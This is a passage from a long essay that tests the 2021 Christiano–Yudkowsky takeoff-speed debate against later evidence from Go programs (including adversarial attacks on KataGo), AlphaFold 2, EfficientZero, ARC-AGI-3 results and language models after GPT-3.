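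Shogi helps separate the two explanations. It is about as irregular as chess, but far fewer people had written programs for it, and its best programs had only recently beaten human champions. AlphaZero beat Elmo, the champion shogi program, by 90 games to 8 with 2 draws, a lead of about 400 Elo points. The gain was therefore larger than in chess, even though shogi's rules did not suit the network. Draws are rare in shogi, which accounts for some of the difference, and three games (chess, shogi and Go) are too few to settle the question. On the whole, though, the results favour Christiano's explanation.

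DeepMind's rivals in Go were also not very far behind. Results listed by computer-go.info show the program Zen beating 6-dan professionals in mid-2016 with two free stones. That November, playing without a handicap, it won one game of a three-game match against Cho Chikun, one of the most successful Japanese players ever, who won the other two.

### Superhuman programs that lose to amateurs

In the September logs, both men doubted that Elo still meant much far above human level. Later research supported their doubt. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a freely available Go program that learns in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. Their program won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo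 did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring.

By the usual formula, a program that wins 97 per cent of its games is 600 points stronger than its opponent. Yet human amateurs easily beat the attacking program. A single scale of strength cannot represent this, because each of the three players beats one of the others. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the attacking program's method and beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without help from a computer during play. Tom Tseng and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences for Go programs, but newly trained attackers still won most games against each.

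AlphaGo Zero had shown a milder version of this unevenness. The ladder, a simple chase that can run across the whole board, is one of the first things a human beginner learns. AlphaGo Zero learned it only late in training, after mastering much subtler ideas.

This fits Yudkowsky's description of neural networks as learning many shallow patterns without a deeper core. It also makes AlphaGo a poor model for how such a core would arrive, because a program can evidently far outplay the best humans in ordinary games without reliably understanding what it means to surround a group of stones.

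### Would AI research be like Go?

Christiano lost the argument about the size of the jump. He began by saying that Yudkowsky overestimated it, and ended by estimating it at ten years. A forecaster who extended the Elo trend in early 2015 would have predicted a program's victory over Lee Sedol about seven years too late, which is the kind of mistake Yudkowsky warned against. Yudkowsky was less justified in treating the jump as a defeat for Christiano in particular, since neither of them had forecast it.

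They still disagreed about whether AGI would arrive in a similar way. "If AI-improving-AI was like AlphaZero, then it would happen extremely fast," Christiano said. He thought it would not be like AlphaZero, because a newcomer would be competing with an industry that had already spent trillions on research. The comparison with chess strengthens that argument, provided that the industry's researchers are working on the methods that lead to AGI. Of the thousands of people working on neural networks in 2014, hardly any were working on Go.

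AlphaGo also shows how little warning outsiders can get when a field is neglected. Inside DeepMind, progress may have looked gradual, and AlphaGo Zero's rating rose smoothly from hour to hour as it trained. But the company kept the match against Fan Hui secret until its paper came out on 27 January 2016, six weeks before the first game against Lee Sedol.

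## AlphaFold 2: a jump in accuracy, and what it was worth

Christiano attributed the jump in Go to neglect. That explanation is harder to apply to AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's next famous result, because research groups had been competing to predict the shapes of proteins since 1994. In late 2020, AlphaFold 2 did so much better than its rivals that the contest's organisers declared the problem solved for single proteins.

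A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and most proteins work only once the chain has folded into a particular shape. The order of the amino acids largely determines that shape, but a chain could fold in an enormous number of ways, so predicting the shape from the order is hard. Measuring the shape in a laboratory takes months to years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), the paper that describes AlphaFold 2, reports that around 100,000 proteins had measured structures, out of billions whose amino acid order was known.

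The contest, CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), takes place every two years. The organisers send out the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have recently solved but not released, or are about to solve. Teams have three weeks to predict the shapes. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped to assess the 2020 round, call the contest "doubly blind" in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021), because the teams don't know the structures and the assessors don't know whose predictions they are judging.

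The main score, the global distance test (GDT), runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay a prediction over the measured structure, find the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions, and average the four percentages. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. Random guesses score around 20, a prediction with the right overall shape scores about 70, and one that scores above 95 is about as accurate as an experiment.

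### How many years of progress?

*Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) reports the best median scores on the hardest targets, which are proteins that resemble no known structure. The last two columns below assume that scores would otherwise have risen by five points a year.

| Round | Best median score on hard targets | Years of progress in the gain | Years ahead of trend |
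|---|---|---|---|
| CASP12, 2016 | about 40 | – | – |
| CASP13, 2018 (AlphaFold) | 58.9 | about 4 | about 2 |
| CASP14, 2020 (AlphaFold 2) | 87 | about 5½ | about 3½ |

The five points come from a blog post, *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13* (automatic-ally, 2018), which put AlphaFold's gain at about 1.8 times the recent average. A gain of 18 or 19 points therefore implies an average of roughly ten points per two-year round. By this measure, neither program comes close to the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts counted in its survey of technologies.

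But progress had been much slower in the late 2000s and early 2010s. Even if the 1994 contestants did no better than chance, the best score rose by only about 20 points in the 22 years to 2016, or 0.9 a year. At that rate, AlphaFold's gain equals 21 years of progress and AlphaFold 2's equals 31. These year counts are probably too high, because the organisers look for proteins that are hard for current programs, which holds scores down as the programs improve.

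The biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, who had built a structure prediction program, expected in 2018 that scores above 90 for most targets would not arrive until the late 2020s. AlphaFold 2 reached a median of 92.4 across all targets in 2020. "Never in my life had I expected to see a scientific advance so rapid," AlQuraishi wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). He considered AlphaFold's 2018 result faster than usual but within the normal range of academic progress.

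Progress on single proteins then levelled off. The highest score on a stricter version of the test rose from 71.6 in 2022 to 77.4 in 2024, but the targets had probably become easier. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* reports that the score of ColabFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 that had barely changed, rose from 64.7 to 72.2 over the same period.

### One insight or many parts?

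Programs before AlphaFold 2 already used clues from evolution. As *Starting at Go* explains, amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as species evolve. Programs collected related sequences from many species, reduced them to statistics about pairs of amino acids, and used a neural network to predict the distance between each pair. A separate procedure then looked for a shape to fit the distances, which could contradict one another. For example, if amino acid A is 3 ångströms from B and B is 4 from C, A cannot be 9 from C.

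AlphaFold 2 works from the related sequences themselves. Its network has 48 blocks, which pass information back and forth between a table of sequences and a table of pairs of amino acids. Some operations handle three amino acids at a time, which helps keep the distances consistent. A final module places the amino acids in space, and the program feeds the result back through the network up to three times, which is called recycling. Because one network does nearly everything, training can adjust all its parts together to improve the final shape. DeepMind also had an early version predict the structures of about 350,000 sequences, then trained a new network on the most confident predictions alongside measured structures.

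Jumper and colleagues tested these ideas by removing components and retraining the network. They concluded that "a variety of different mechanisms" contributed to its accuracy. A network with either of the two kinds of three-way operation was highly accurate, and one with both was better. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021), AlQuraishi wrote that he was most surprised by how little accuracy fell when DeepMind removed the attention mechanism that works directly in three dimensions, which outsiders had expected to be central. Accuracy fell considerably only when DeepMind also removed recycling. He thought removing recycling alone also had little effect, but a reader pointed to a substantial loss in the published results.

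The sequence databases could also stand in for one another. The average score in the 2020 contest would have fallen by 0.4 points without one large database and by 0.7 without another, but by 6.1 without both.

In *Quantifying the Role of OpenFold Components in Protein Structure Prediction*, Hayes and Krishnan (2025) switched off parts of OpenFold, an open reproduction of AlphaFold 2, without retraining it, and measured the effect on predictions for 154 proteins. Keeping only one kind of attention lowered accuracy by a median of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Skipping either set of simple layers that process the results of attention lowered it by about 0.8, which ruined most predictions. But nearly all networks of this type have such layers, and a network retrained without them might compensate for their absence, so the result doesn't show that they were the decisive invention.

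AlphaFold 2 was therefore a combination of many parts, several of which could partly replace others. AlQuraishi thought it contained the equivalent of "six or seven solid ML papers". In *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, couteiral, a researcher who entered the field in 2017, adds that the sudden breakthrough owed much to a decade of slow work on evolutionary clues. Yudkowsky had also described AlphaFold 2 as a combination of many pieces, but it is a poor example of a system that starts working only once it has its last piece.

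### The second shock

AlphaFold 2 impressed Yudkowsky because it shocked the field even after AlphaFold had done so. In his commentary on "Takeoff Speeds", which he and Christiano published, he said one could probably find precedents for its pieces scattered around AI research. In his view, DeepMind's advantage was that it alone knew how to combine them into something so complicated without an example to copy.

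The contest results support him on this. In 2018, DeepMind had explained AlphaFold in enough detail for many groups to reproduce its results quickly, so rivals had time to learn from it before the 2020 contest. They did improve, and the runner-up in 2020 was about as good as AlQuraishi had expected the field to be in 2022. Yet its median error was 2.8 ångströms, against 0.96 for AlphaFold 2, which made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets. After reading the full paper, AlQuraishi estimated that academic researchers would have needed at least another five or six years to match AlphaFold 2.

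He attributed much of the lead to how DeepMind organised its work. Its researchers were experienced professionals who stayed for years and worked towards one goal, while university laboratories depend on students and junior researchers who soon leave and need publications of their own. Computing power mattered less. Training one network took 128 cores of Google's TPU chips about eleven days, or roughly 34,000 core-hours, which would cost about $34,000 at the public price of about $1 per core-hour. DeepMind trained several networks, though, and must have spent much more on experiments.

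Christiano had asked Yudkowsky for a precedent for a "weird powerful prototype" that went straight from doing nothing to having a large impact. Yudkowsky asked whether AlphaFold 2 counted, or whether Christiano would reject it because it hadn't doubled the world economy. Christiano replied that he had "no idea what AlphaFold 2 is good for" or how many people worked on the problem, and guessed that its value was "pretty small". He said he would be surprised if a project costing $X produced a result worth far more than $X. He wouldn't be surprised by a result worth much less, or by one worth ten times as much if somebody had picked the example because it worked well.

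His doubts about the size of the field were only partly justified. The 2020 contest had 146 entries, and the leading academic groups usually finished close together. But most of the teams were small, and AlQuraishi had criticised drug companies for not investing in the problem. The field was active but lacked the heavy commercial investment that Christiano expects to make progress smooth. AlphaFold 2 is therefore a better example for Yudkowsky than Go was, but it still doesn't test what happens in a rich industry.

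### What followed

Rivals caught up much faster once they knew such accuracy was possible. In June 2021, about seven months after the contest results, David Baker's group at the University of Washington released RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. Its developers had heard DeepMind outline its approach, so the seven-month gap doesn't measure how long they would have taken to get there independently. DeepMind published its code in July without the training code, which OpenFold's developers later wrote themselves.

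DeepMind also released its predictions. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* reported that experiments had covered 17 per cent of the amino acids in human proteins, and that AlphaFold 2 made confident predictions for 58 per cent. By 2023 the public database covered more than 214 million sequences. In 2024, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures, and Baker received the other half for designing new proteins. AlphaFold 3, published that May, extended the method to proteins bound to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Other groups released similar open programs within months.

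Laboratories kept doing experiments. In 2025, the Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, estimated that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 per cent more new experimental structures than they otherwise would have. How much of this increase AlphaFold 2 caused is uncertain, because productive laboratories may also adopt new tools sooner. But some effect is plausible, since a predicted shape helps crystallographers interpret their X-ray data.

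The evidence on drug discovery is more mixed. Masha Karelina and colleagues (2023) used AlphaFold 2's structures to predict how drugs attach to a large family of proteins on the surface of cells. The structures were more accurate than older computer models, but the predictions were no better than those made from the older models and much worse than those made from experimental structures. Jiankun Lyu and colleagues (2024) had more success searching huge libraries of molecules for ones that bind to either of two proteins, only one of which belongs to that family. They found molecules that bind about as often with AlphaFold 2's structures as with experimental ones.

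### Accuracy, use and economic value

Yudkowsky argued that AlphaFold 2, unlike the first AlphaFold, was good enough to start replacing other ways of determining protein structures. Events after 2020 support his idea of a usefulness threshold. The first AlphaFold mainly interested people who predicted structures, but within two years of the 2020 contest biologists in many fields were using AlphaFold 2, so scientific use jumped more clearly than accuracy did.

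Different uses have different accuracy thresholds, however. AlQuraishi thought that errors of 3 or 4 ångströms were acceptable for many questions in biology, so the runner-up in 2020 was already accurate enough for some of them. Drug design often requires errors to be below 1 ångström. It also often requires a structure with the drug attached, and AlphaFold 2 could not predict such structures. When a technology has many uses, its total value can rise fairly smoothly even if each use begins suddenly. This favours Christiano's view of value if no single use matters far more than the rest.

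Christiano's guess that AlphaFold 2 had little value nevertheless looks wrong by his own rule. If 20 people worked on it for four years at $500,000 each per year, the project cost about $40 million. The Nobel committee counted more than two million users by 2024. If the program saved each of them one day's work, worth $200, it was worth $400 million, ten times its cost. Many users must have saved far more, since a single structure can take months to measure. AlphaFold 2 was therefore probably valuable enough to surprise Christiano, even allowing for Yudkowsky's choice of a success as his example.

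Very little of this value shows up as income, because DeepMind gave the predictions away. Even $400 million is about 0.0004 per cent of a year's world output. Most of the money drug companies have agreed to pay for the technology depends on results. In January 2024, Eli Lilly and Novartis agreed to pay DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs a total of $82.5 million upfront and almost $3 billion more if the research succeeds.

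AlQuraishi predicted in 2020 that drug discovery would change little in the short term, because most of the cost comes later, when companies test whether a drug works in the body. If finding structures accounted for, say, 2 per cent of the cost of a drug, making them free would save at most 2 per cent. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that AlphaFold 2 had not affected the real world much, and blamed regulation. Trials are slow partly because of regulators, but also because nobody can yet predict from a protein's shape what a drug will do to a patient. A more capable AI might be able to predict this without any change in the law.

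### What a protein program can show about a core

AlphaFold 2 only predicts protein structures. It learned from about 175,000 measured structures and a vast collection of sequences, and it had a clear score to improve. Its accuracy drops substantially when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare. It predicts the final shape of a protein chain but does not explain how the chain folds. Yudkowsky expected neural networks to achieve a lot in fields with huge datasets without being deeply general, so he could accept AlphaFold 2's success without counting it as a step towards the core of general intelligence.

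People adapted some of AlphaFold 2's methods from other fields. Researchers first developed attention for translating languages, and DeepMind's staff adapted it to proteins, which took years. What AlphaFold 2 learned about proteins didn't make it any better at Go. A system with Yudkowsky's core would adapt methods from other fields itself, and being good at one subject would help it learn the next.

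## EfficientZero: a test that arose during the debate

Christiano and Yudkowsky already knew the results when they argued about Go and AlphaFold 2, so each could suspect the other of hindsight. EfficientZero, however, appeared while they were still debating. Researchers from Tsinghua University and the University of California, Berkeley, released the program at the start of November 2021. It learned Atari video games from about two hours of play on each. On the morning of 3 November, Yudkowsky told the chatroom that the result, if true, struck him as "straight-up falsifying Paul's view as applied to modern-day AI". Two days later he had largely withdrawn this, and by the end of the month he had conceded that the episode counted slightly in Christiano's favour.

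### Two hours of Atari

EfficientZero uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards, such as points in a game. Such programs usually need far more practice than people do. DQN, an earlier program from DeepMind, for example, played each Atari game for 200 million frames, or about 925 hours. A program is "sample-efficient" if it needs little experience to reach a given level of skill.

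The Atari 100k benchmark measures this by allowing a program only 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. The program repeats each action for four frames, so it sees 400,000 frames, or about two hours of play. The human testers also had two hours to get used to each game. A score of 0 matches random play, and a score of 1 matches the human testers. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, reported these results:

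| Program | Practice per game | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero (retrained for this test) | 2 hours | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| SPR, the previous record holder | 2 hours | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| EfficientZero | 2 hours | 1.94 | 1.09 |
| DQN | 925 hours | 2.20 | 0.96 |

Breakout inflates EfficientZero's mean score. EfficientZero scored 14 times the human level in that game, and without it the mean falls to 1.45. It beat the human testers in 14 of the 26 games. The researchers trained a separate network for each game, so nothing the program learned in one could help it in another. The benchmark also leaves out games such as Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player has to do a great deal before earning any points.

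### What EfficientZero added to MuZero

DeepMind's MuZero, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), extended AlphaZero to games whose rules the program isn't given. It converts the screen into an internal state, a long list of numbers. For any action it might take, it predicts the next internal state and the reward. It then searches through these predicted futures to choose an action, much as AlphaZero searches through real moves.

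DeepMind trained MuZero to predict only rewards, good actions and how well the game would go. Each reward is a single number, and many games give few rewards, so MuZero can learn little from two hours of play. EfficientZero learns more from every step. After each action, it converts the actual next screen into an internal state of at least several hundred numbers, and training pushes its earlier prediction towards that state. A reader of the paper remarked that MuZero had a network where a predictor should go, and that EfficientZero finally trained it as one.

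Ye and colleagues made two other changes. EfficientZero predicts the total reward over the next few steps instead of the reward at each step, because in Pong, for example, it is easier to predict that a player will miss the ball than exactly when. It also relies less on the rewards in old games, because it played them when it was less skilled, and runs a new search to estimate what would have followed. Removing only self-prediction lowered the mean score from 1.94 to 0.88, while removing either of the other changes alone lowered it to about 1.5.

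SPR already learned to predict its own future states, but it chose its actions without search. Christiano summarized EfficientZero as combining SPR's better predictions with MuZero's search. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher in the chatroom, thought this combination was so obvious that she couldn't understand why DeepMind hadn't done it, and offered to ask a friend there.

### How large was the jump?

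Yudkowsky had compared the amount of training EfficientZero received with the 200 million frames on which DeepMind trained MuZero. The comparison suggested that EfficientZero learned hundreds or thousands of times more efficiently, but MuZero had also reached far higher scores. Shah compared scores instead and found that EfficientZero's were 2.7 to 2.8 times the previous record, which he called a bigger deal than he had first thought but "not crazy". Yudkowsky objected that a ratio of scores means little. He wanted to know how much more training the older program would need to match EfficientZero, and Christiano agreed that this was the right measure.

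Nobody had run that experiment. Yudkowsky asked the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2021) about it in *EfficientZero*, a discussion that had begun the day before. Gwern estimated from a chart that EfficientZero scored about 190 per cent of human level and MuZero 50 per cent. If scores rise in proportion to practice, MuZero would need 190/50 = 3.8 times as much practice to match EfficientZero. This is probably too low, because learning usually slows as a program improves. Christiano also suspected that the true figure was above four. Yudkowsky emailed the paper's first author and learned that the team had not measured it, because long training runs cost too much.

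Christiano guessed that the best method had become about four times as efficient in one year, twice as efficient in the next, and four times as efficient with EfficientZero. Given that record, he considered another fourfold gain "not mindblowing". Dorner (2021) had found in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* that the sample efficiency of Atari programs doubled every 10 to 18 months. At that rate, efficiency would have grown by a factor of 2.5 to 5.3 in the two years since MuZero, so a fourfold gain was normal. In the discussion under *EfficientZero*, Dorner judged the result a bit better than expected for the year but not extremely far off the trend.

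Christiano's argument that the old record was easy to beat was weaker. He pointed out that "stapling together" MuZero and SPR would have beaten it, and taking the better of the two programs in each game does raise the mean from 0.70 to 0.91. But that increase is only about a sixth of EfficientZero's gain, most of which came from making the two methods work together.

### DeepMind's version and the "Bayes point"

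On 4 November, Christiano found that DeepMind had just released a similar method. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) added self-prediction to MuZero and tested it on Procgen, a set of 16 games that generate new levels. The average score on unseen levels rose from 0.50 to 0.64. With a related training method, MuZero matched its old score after a third of the practice. Barnes's friend reported that DeepMind had tried the idea earlier, when it was not focused on learning from little data, and had dropped it because it didn't help.

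The next day, Karnofsky asked why the conversation had carried on as if nothing had changed. He had understood Yudkowsky to be claiming at least a tenfold gain, and expected him to say "never mind" if it was only fourfold. Yudkowsky accepted the criticism. He had at first thought the gain was between tenfold and a hundredfold, and he agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was the standard speed of software improvement and no challenge to Christiano at all.

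He added that the invention that matters might not produce a large gain on a benchmark. In the story he was drafting about the end of the world, Google researchers publish what looks like a 20 per cent improvement, but it lets another system keep learning while it works, which had not been possible before. If so, a smooth graph of Atari scores would not refute his view, but a jump in the graph would also have been weak evidence for it, which makes his first reaction harder to justify.

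On 26 November, Christiano listed three things that had turned out as he expected: the gain was much smaller than Yudkowsky first believed, DeepMind already had similar results, and DeepMind had not cared much about this measure. He said he should get some credit whenever events looked boring to him. Yudkowsky broadly agreed and told him, "you win a Bayes point".

The name comes from Bayes' rule, which states how evidence should change a belief. The likelihood ratio is the probability that one view gives to the evidence divided by the probability that the other view gives to it. Multiplying the earlier odds between the views by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Christiano's view gave each of the three outcomes an 80 per cent chance and Yudkowsky's gave each 60 per cent. If the outcomes are independent, the ratio is (0.8/0.6)³, or about 2.4, and an onlooker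 who began at 50 per cent for Christiano should move to 70 per cent. But if the outcomes always occur together, they count as a single outcome with a ratio of 1.33, and the onlooker should move only to 57 per cent.

The lower figure is closer to the truth. A laboratory that doesn't care about a measure leaves easy gains for others, so the outcomes are connected. Christiano had said on 4 November that he wasn't sure whether DeepMind's unpublished result was more likely on his view than on Yudkowsky's, yet three weeks later he counted it in his favour. Neither man had written down any probabilities beforehand. Yudkowsky gave a better reason for conceding, which was that he had rushed in with exciting news without allowing for how such news tends to be exaggerated.

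### Does the decisive work happen in a crowd?

Yudkowsky anticipated that Christiano might explain the jump, if it proved real, by neglect. If nobody had worked hard on improving MuZero for two years, he said, the research that leads into AGI might be just as neglected. Ngo pressed the same point. DeepMind wanted to build AGI and believed that games and sample efficiency were on the way there, so its lack of effort seemed to count against the idea that people work hard on whatever leads to AGI. Christiano answered that learning Atari games in two hours mostly meant learning to see and had almost no economic value, and that Atari was a shrinking part of DeepMind's work.

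In this exchange, Christiano accepted that his view depends on AGI coming from mainstream research. He ranked sample-efficient Atari as the least crowded of several fields, followed by language modelling in 2016, computer vision in 2014, language modelling in 2021 and computer vision in 2021. He expected anything close to transformative AI to be far more crowded than all of these, and at least a thousand times less neglected than EfficientZero's area. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had called MuZero the central model of the time for approaching AGI. One commenter on Gwern's post similarly thought that work on language had been a distraction that delayed AGI.

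The leading systems of 2025 and 2026 came from language models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the system of that name to years of work on pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data), reinforcement learning and alignment. Reinforcement learning became important again, but developers applied it to models that had already learned from human writing. Yudkowsky therefore picked the wrong line of research, though he was right that learning from rewards would matter.

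Christiano's assumption has held up so far, since thousands of researchers and enormous sums of money now go into these systems. But in 2016, by his own ranking, language modelling was only one step above research on Atari games. An observer who looked for AGI only in that year's most crowded fields would have missed language modelling. Christiano's view still holds because language modelling had years to attract people and money before its effects became large, and this is the part of his claim that matters for warning. A real test of the assumption would require somebody to build the kind of AI that Yudkowsky had in mind.

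### Learning games since 2021

Progress on Atari 100k has been slow. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) named EfficientZero's direct successor, EfficientZero V2, as the record holder. Several other programs that learn a model of the game had mean scores between 0.96 and 1.46, below what EfficientZero reached in 2021. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, November 2026) raised the score of BBF, a strong program that does not plan ahead, from 0.84 to 0.96 by combining five copies of it. These scores are averages that leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. By a rough calculation from its published scores, EfficientZero would get about 1.03 on this measure. The five copies took eight times as much computation as one. Making a single network about five times as large lowered the score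 to 0.72, so researchers cannot make progress on this benchmark simply by scaling up, as they did with language models.

Language models, meanwhile, have learned to play unfamiliar games from very little experience. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them, but in March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model reached 30.2 per cent in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent when it could keep its private reasoning from one move to the next. In the latter case, it needed fewer actions than the typical human tester on 96 per cent of levels. Like MuZero, it built a model of each game and searched for good moves,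 writing down the rules in its own shorthand and using them to plan.

Astra had been trained on an immense amount of human knowledge before it saw these games, whereas EfficientZero learned each game from scratch. The two results therefore don't measure the same kind of efficiency, although people also bring a lifetime of experience to a new game. The puzzles are also simpler than Atari games in that they wait for the player to move.

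A rise from below 1 per cent to nearly 100 in six months looks like the sudden change that Yudkowsky expected, and ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change". Part of the rise came from the test set-up. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes how an earlier model improved when it could keep its reasoning and summarise long histories. But even in the standard set-up, the best score doubled in about six weeks. ARC Prize noticed that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, so a modest gain in understanding can turn failure into success on many levels at once.

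But the lead did not last. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a Google model at 97.5 per cent by mid-October and an Anthropic model at 97.7 per cent in early November. Abilities can evidently appear quickly even in a crowded field, as Yudkowsky thought, but rivals there can catch up within about two months, as Christiano expected.

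## Language models after GPT-3: was a piece missing?

In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed about the main weakness of GPT-3, the forerunner of the leading AI systems of 2026. Christiano said it had a "doesn't really get what's going on" quality. Both expected this to disappear before AI transformed the world, but they disagreed about what would make it disappear. The models that followed GPT-3 are therefore the most direct test of whether general intelligence needs a core that GPT-3 lacked.

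GPT-3 is a transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its attention mechanism can use information from any earlier token when processing each new one. OpenAI trained it to predict the next token in about 300 billion tokens of text. It has 96 layers and 175 billion parameters. "Stack More Layers" was the participants' shorthand for making such a network bigger without changing its design much.

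### The predictions of 2021

Christiano did not think GPT-3 was missing a core of generality. He expected its successors to "gracefully glide up" to human level, and thought "layer stacking + maybe changing loss" would be enough. GPT-3 was trained to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicted each token, which Christiano considered too noisy a target. He expected later models to seem like a rather dim person well before the decisive period.

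In the same conversation, on 21 September, Yudkowsky said he expected the weakness to go away only after "a big architectural innovation, not Stack More Layers". He counted the transformer as such an innovation, but not small adjustments that keep the numbers inside a network in a workable range. He predicted that GPT-6 or a similar model would contain at least one such innovation. He said it might then persuade somebody in an hour's conversation that it was as smart as a human, though more by fooling people than by being smart.

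In October, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether GPT-3's shallow abilities were evidence for Christiano's view. Yudkowsky conceded that they were some evidence for the similar view of Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. Amodei seemed to have come close to predicting them. But Yudkowsky doubted that the same design would match a human even with 300 trillion parameters and 10 trillion training samples. Such a model would have about 1,700 times as many parameters as GPT-3, and no developer has announced one close to that size.

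Yudkowsky made a riskier claim later in the same conversation. Ngo expected AI without much general intelligence to become better at science than a person of low ability. Yudkowsky suspected that shallow learning would reach its limit below that person's level, and Ngo called this a strong prediction. By late 2026, language models were proving theorems that mathematicians had sought for decades. Either shallow learning goes much further than Yudkowsky thought, or the models stopped being shallow at some point, in which case he needs to identify what changed.

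Every new model changes something, so someone could easily pick out a change afterwards and call it big. To guard against this, Yudkowsky had offered in September to rate five possible changes in advance.

| Possible change | Yudkowsky's rating in 2021 | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing attention with a lookup over a longer text | Borderline; big if the text could be 100 times longer | Models read texts almost 500 times longer, mostly with some form of attention |
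| Layers that solve an optimisation problem internally | Big | Published models use only distant relatives |
| Sharing weights between layers and carrying results over from earlier text | Not large, compared with an existing design that already carried results over | Leading published models do not rely on it |
| Internal random actions, trained by reinforcing those that work | Sounded large, though he was unsure what Christiano meant | Resembles the training of reasoning models |
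| Mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token | Tempted to call it small | Common in large open models |

Christiano observed that by these standards the field was already making more than one big change a year. Yudkowsky replied that big changes are easy to find but seldom bring big improvements. Christiano then restated the question in measurable terms, asking whether future models would stay on the transformer's existing trend, with new ideas giving the same benefit as perhaps 10 to 100 times as much computation, or be radically better.

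### Scale, instructions and experts

Much of the early improvement came from scale. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and described it as a transformer trained to predict the next token, but kept the details secret. By outside estimates, its training used roughly 70 times as much computation as GPT-3's. GPT-4 followed arguments, explained jokes and passed professional exams that earlier models had failed. Yudkowsky said in a 2023 interview that it was in some ways a bit beyond where he had thought this approach would scale.

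The effect of scale is clearer in families of models that differ mainly in size. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Meta's three Llama 3.1 models, trained on about the same amount of text, scored 115 with 8 billion parameters, 125 with 70 billion and 129 with 405 billion. Larger models scored higher, and nothing in the three scores suggests that understanding appears suddenly at a particular size.

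Developers also changed the training objective, as Christiano had suggested they might. GPT-3 had learned to continue documents, so it might respond to a question by writing more questions. In early 2022, OpenAI described how it trained models to follow instructions. People wrote good answers for the model to imitate, and they also ranked the model's own answers. Reinforcement learning then made highly ranked answers more likely. Evaluators preferred the answers of an instruction-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was 135 times as large. Some of GPT-3's apparent confusion had therefore come from its training objective, and fixing it did not require a bigger network.

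Developers did not have to stack more layers, either. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024, has 61 layers, compared with GPT-3's 96. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus has 397 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion for each token, about a tenth as many as GPT-3. It is a mixture of experts, in which a small component sends each token to a few of many specialised blocks. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 50 times as many as were used for GPT-3. Extra computation produced much of the improvement, as Christiano expected, but developers used a large part of it to train on more text.

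The growth in how much text a model can process at once is the most awkward case for Yudkowsky's ratings, because it shows that a change can evidently be rated large without supplying anything like a core. GPT-3 could process 2,048 tokens at once and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can process a million, which is a big change by his stated standard. But the first version of GPT-4 already understood far more than GPT-3, though it normally processed only four times as many tokens (8,192). In 2025, DeepSeek introduced a form of attention that picks out 2,048 relevant earlier tokens for each new one, much like the lookup Christiano had proposed. It reduced the computation needed to process long texts and left performance about the same.

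### Reasoning models: a new objective or the missing ingredient?

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, often using thousands of tokens. Developers train them by giving an ordinary language model problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes many attempts at each problem, choosing each token partly at random. Reinforcement learning then makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Over many rounds, the model learns to check its work and to try something else when it gets stuck.

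The working matters because a transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers. A network with 96 layers can take at most 96 sequential steps before it produces a token. If it writes 10,000 tokens of working and reads each one back, it can take up to 960,000 steps. In multiplication, for example, Nouha Dziri and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 got 59 per cent of products right when both numbers had three digits, but only 4 per cent when both had four. Yuntian Deng of the University of Waterloo found in 2024 that o1 could multiply numbers of up to nine digits with decent accuracy.

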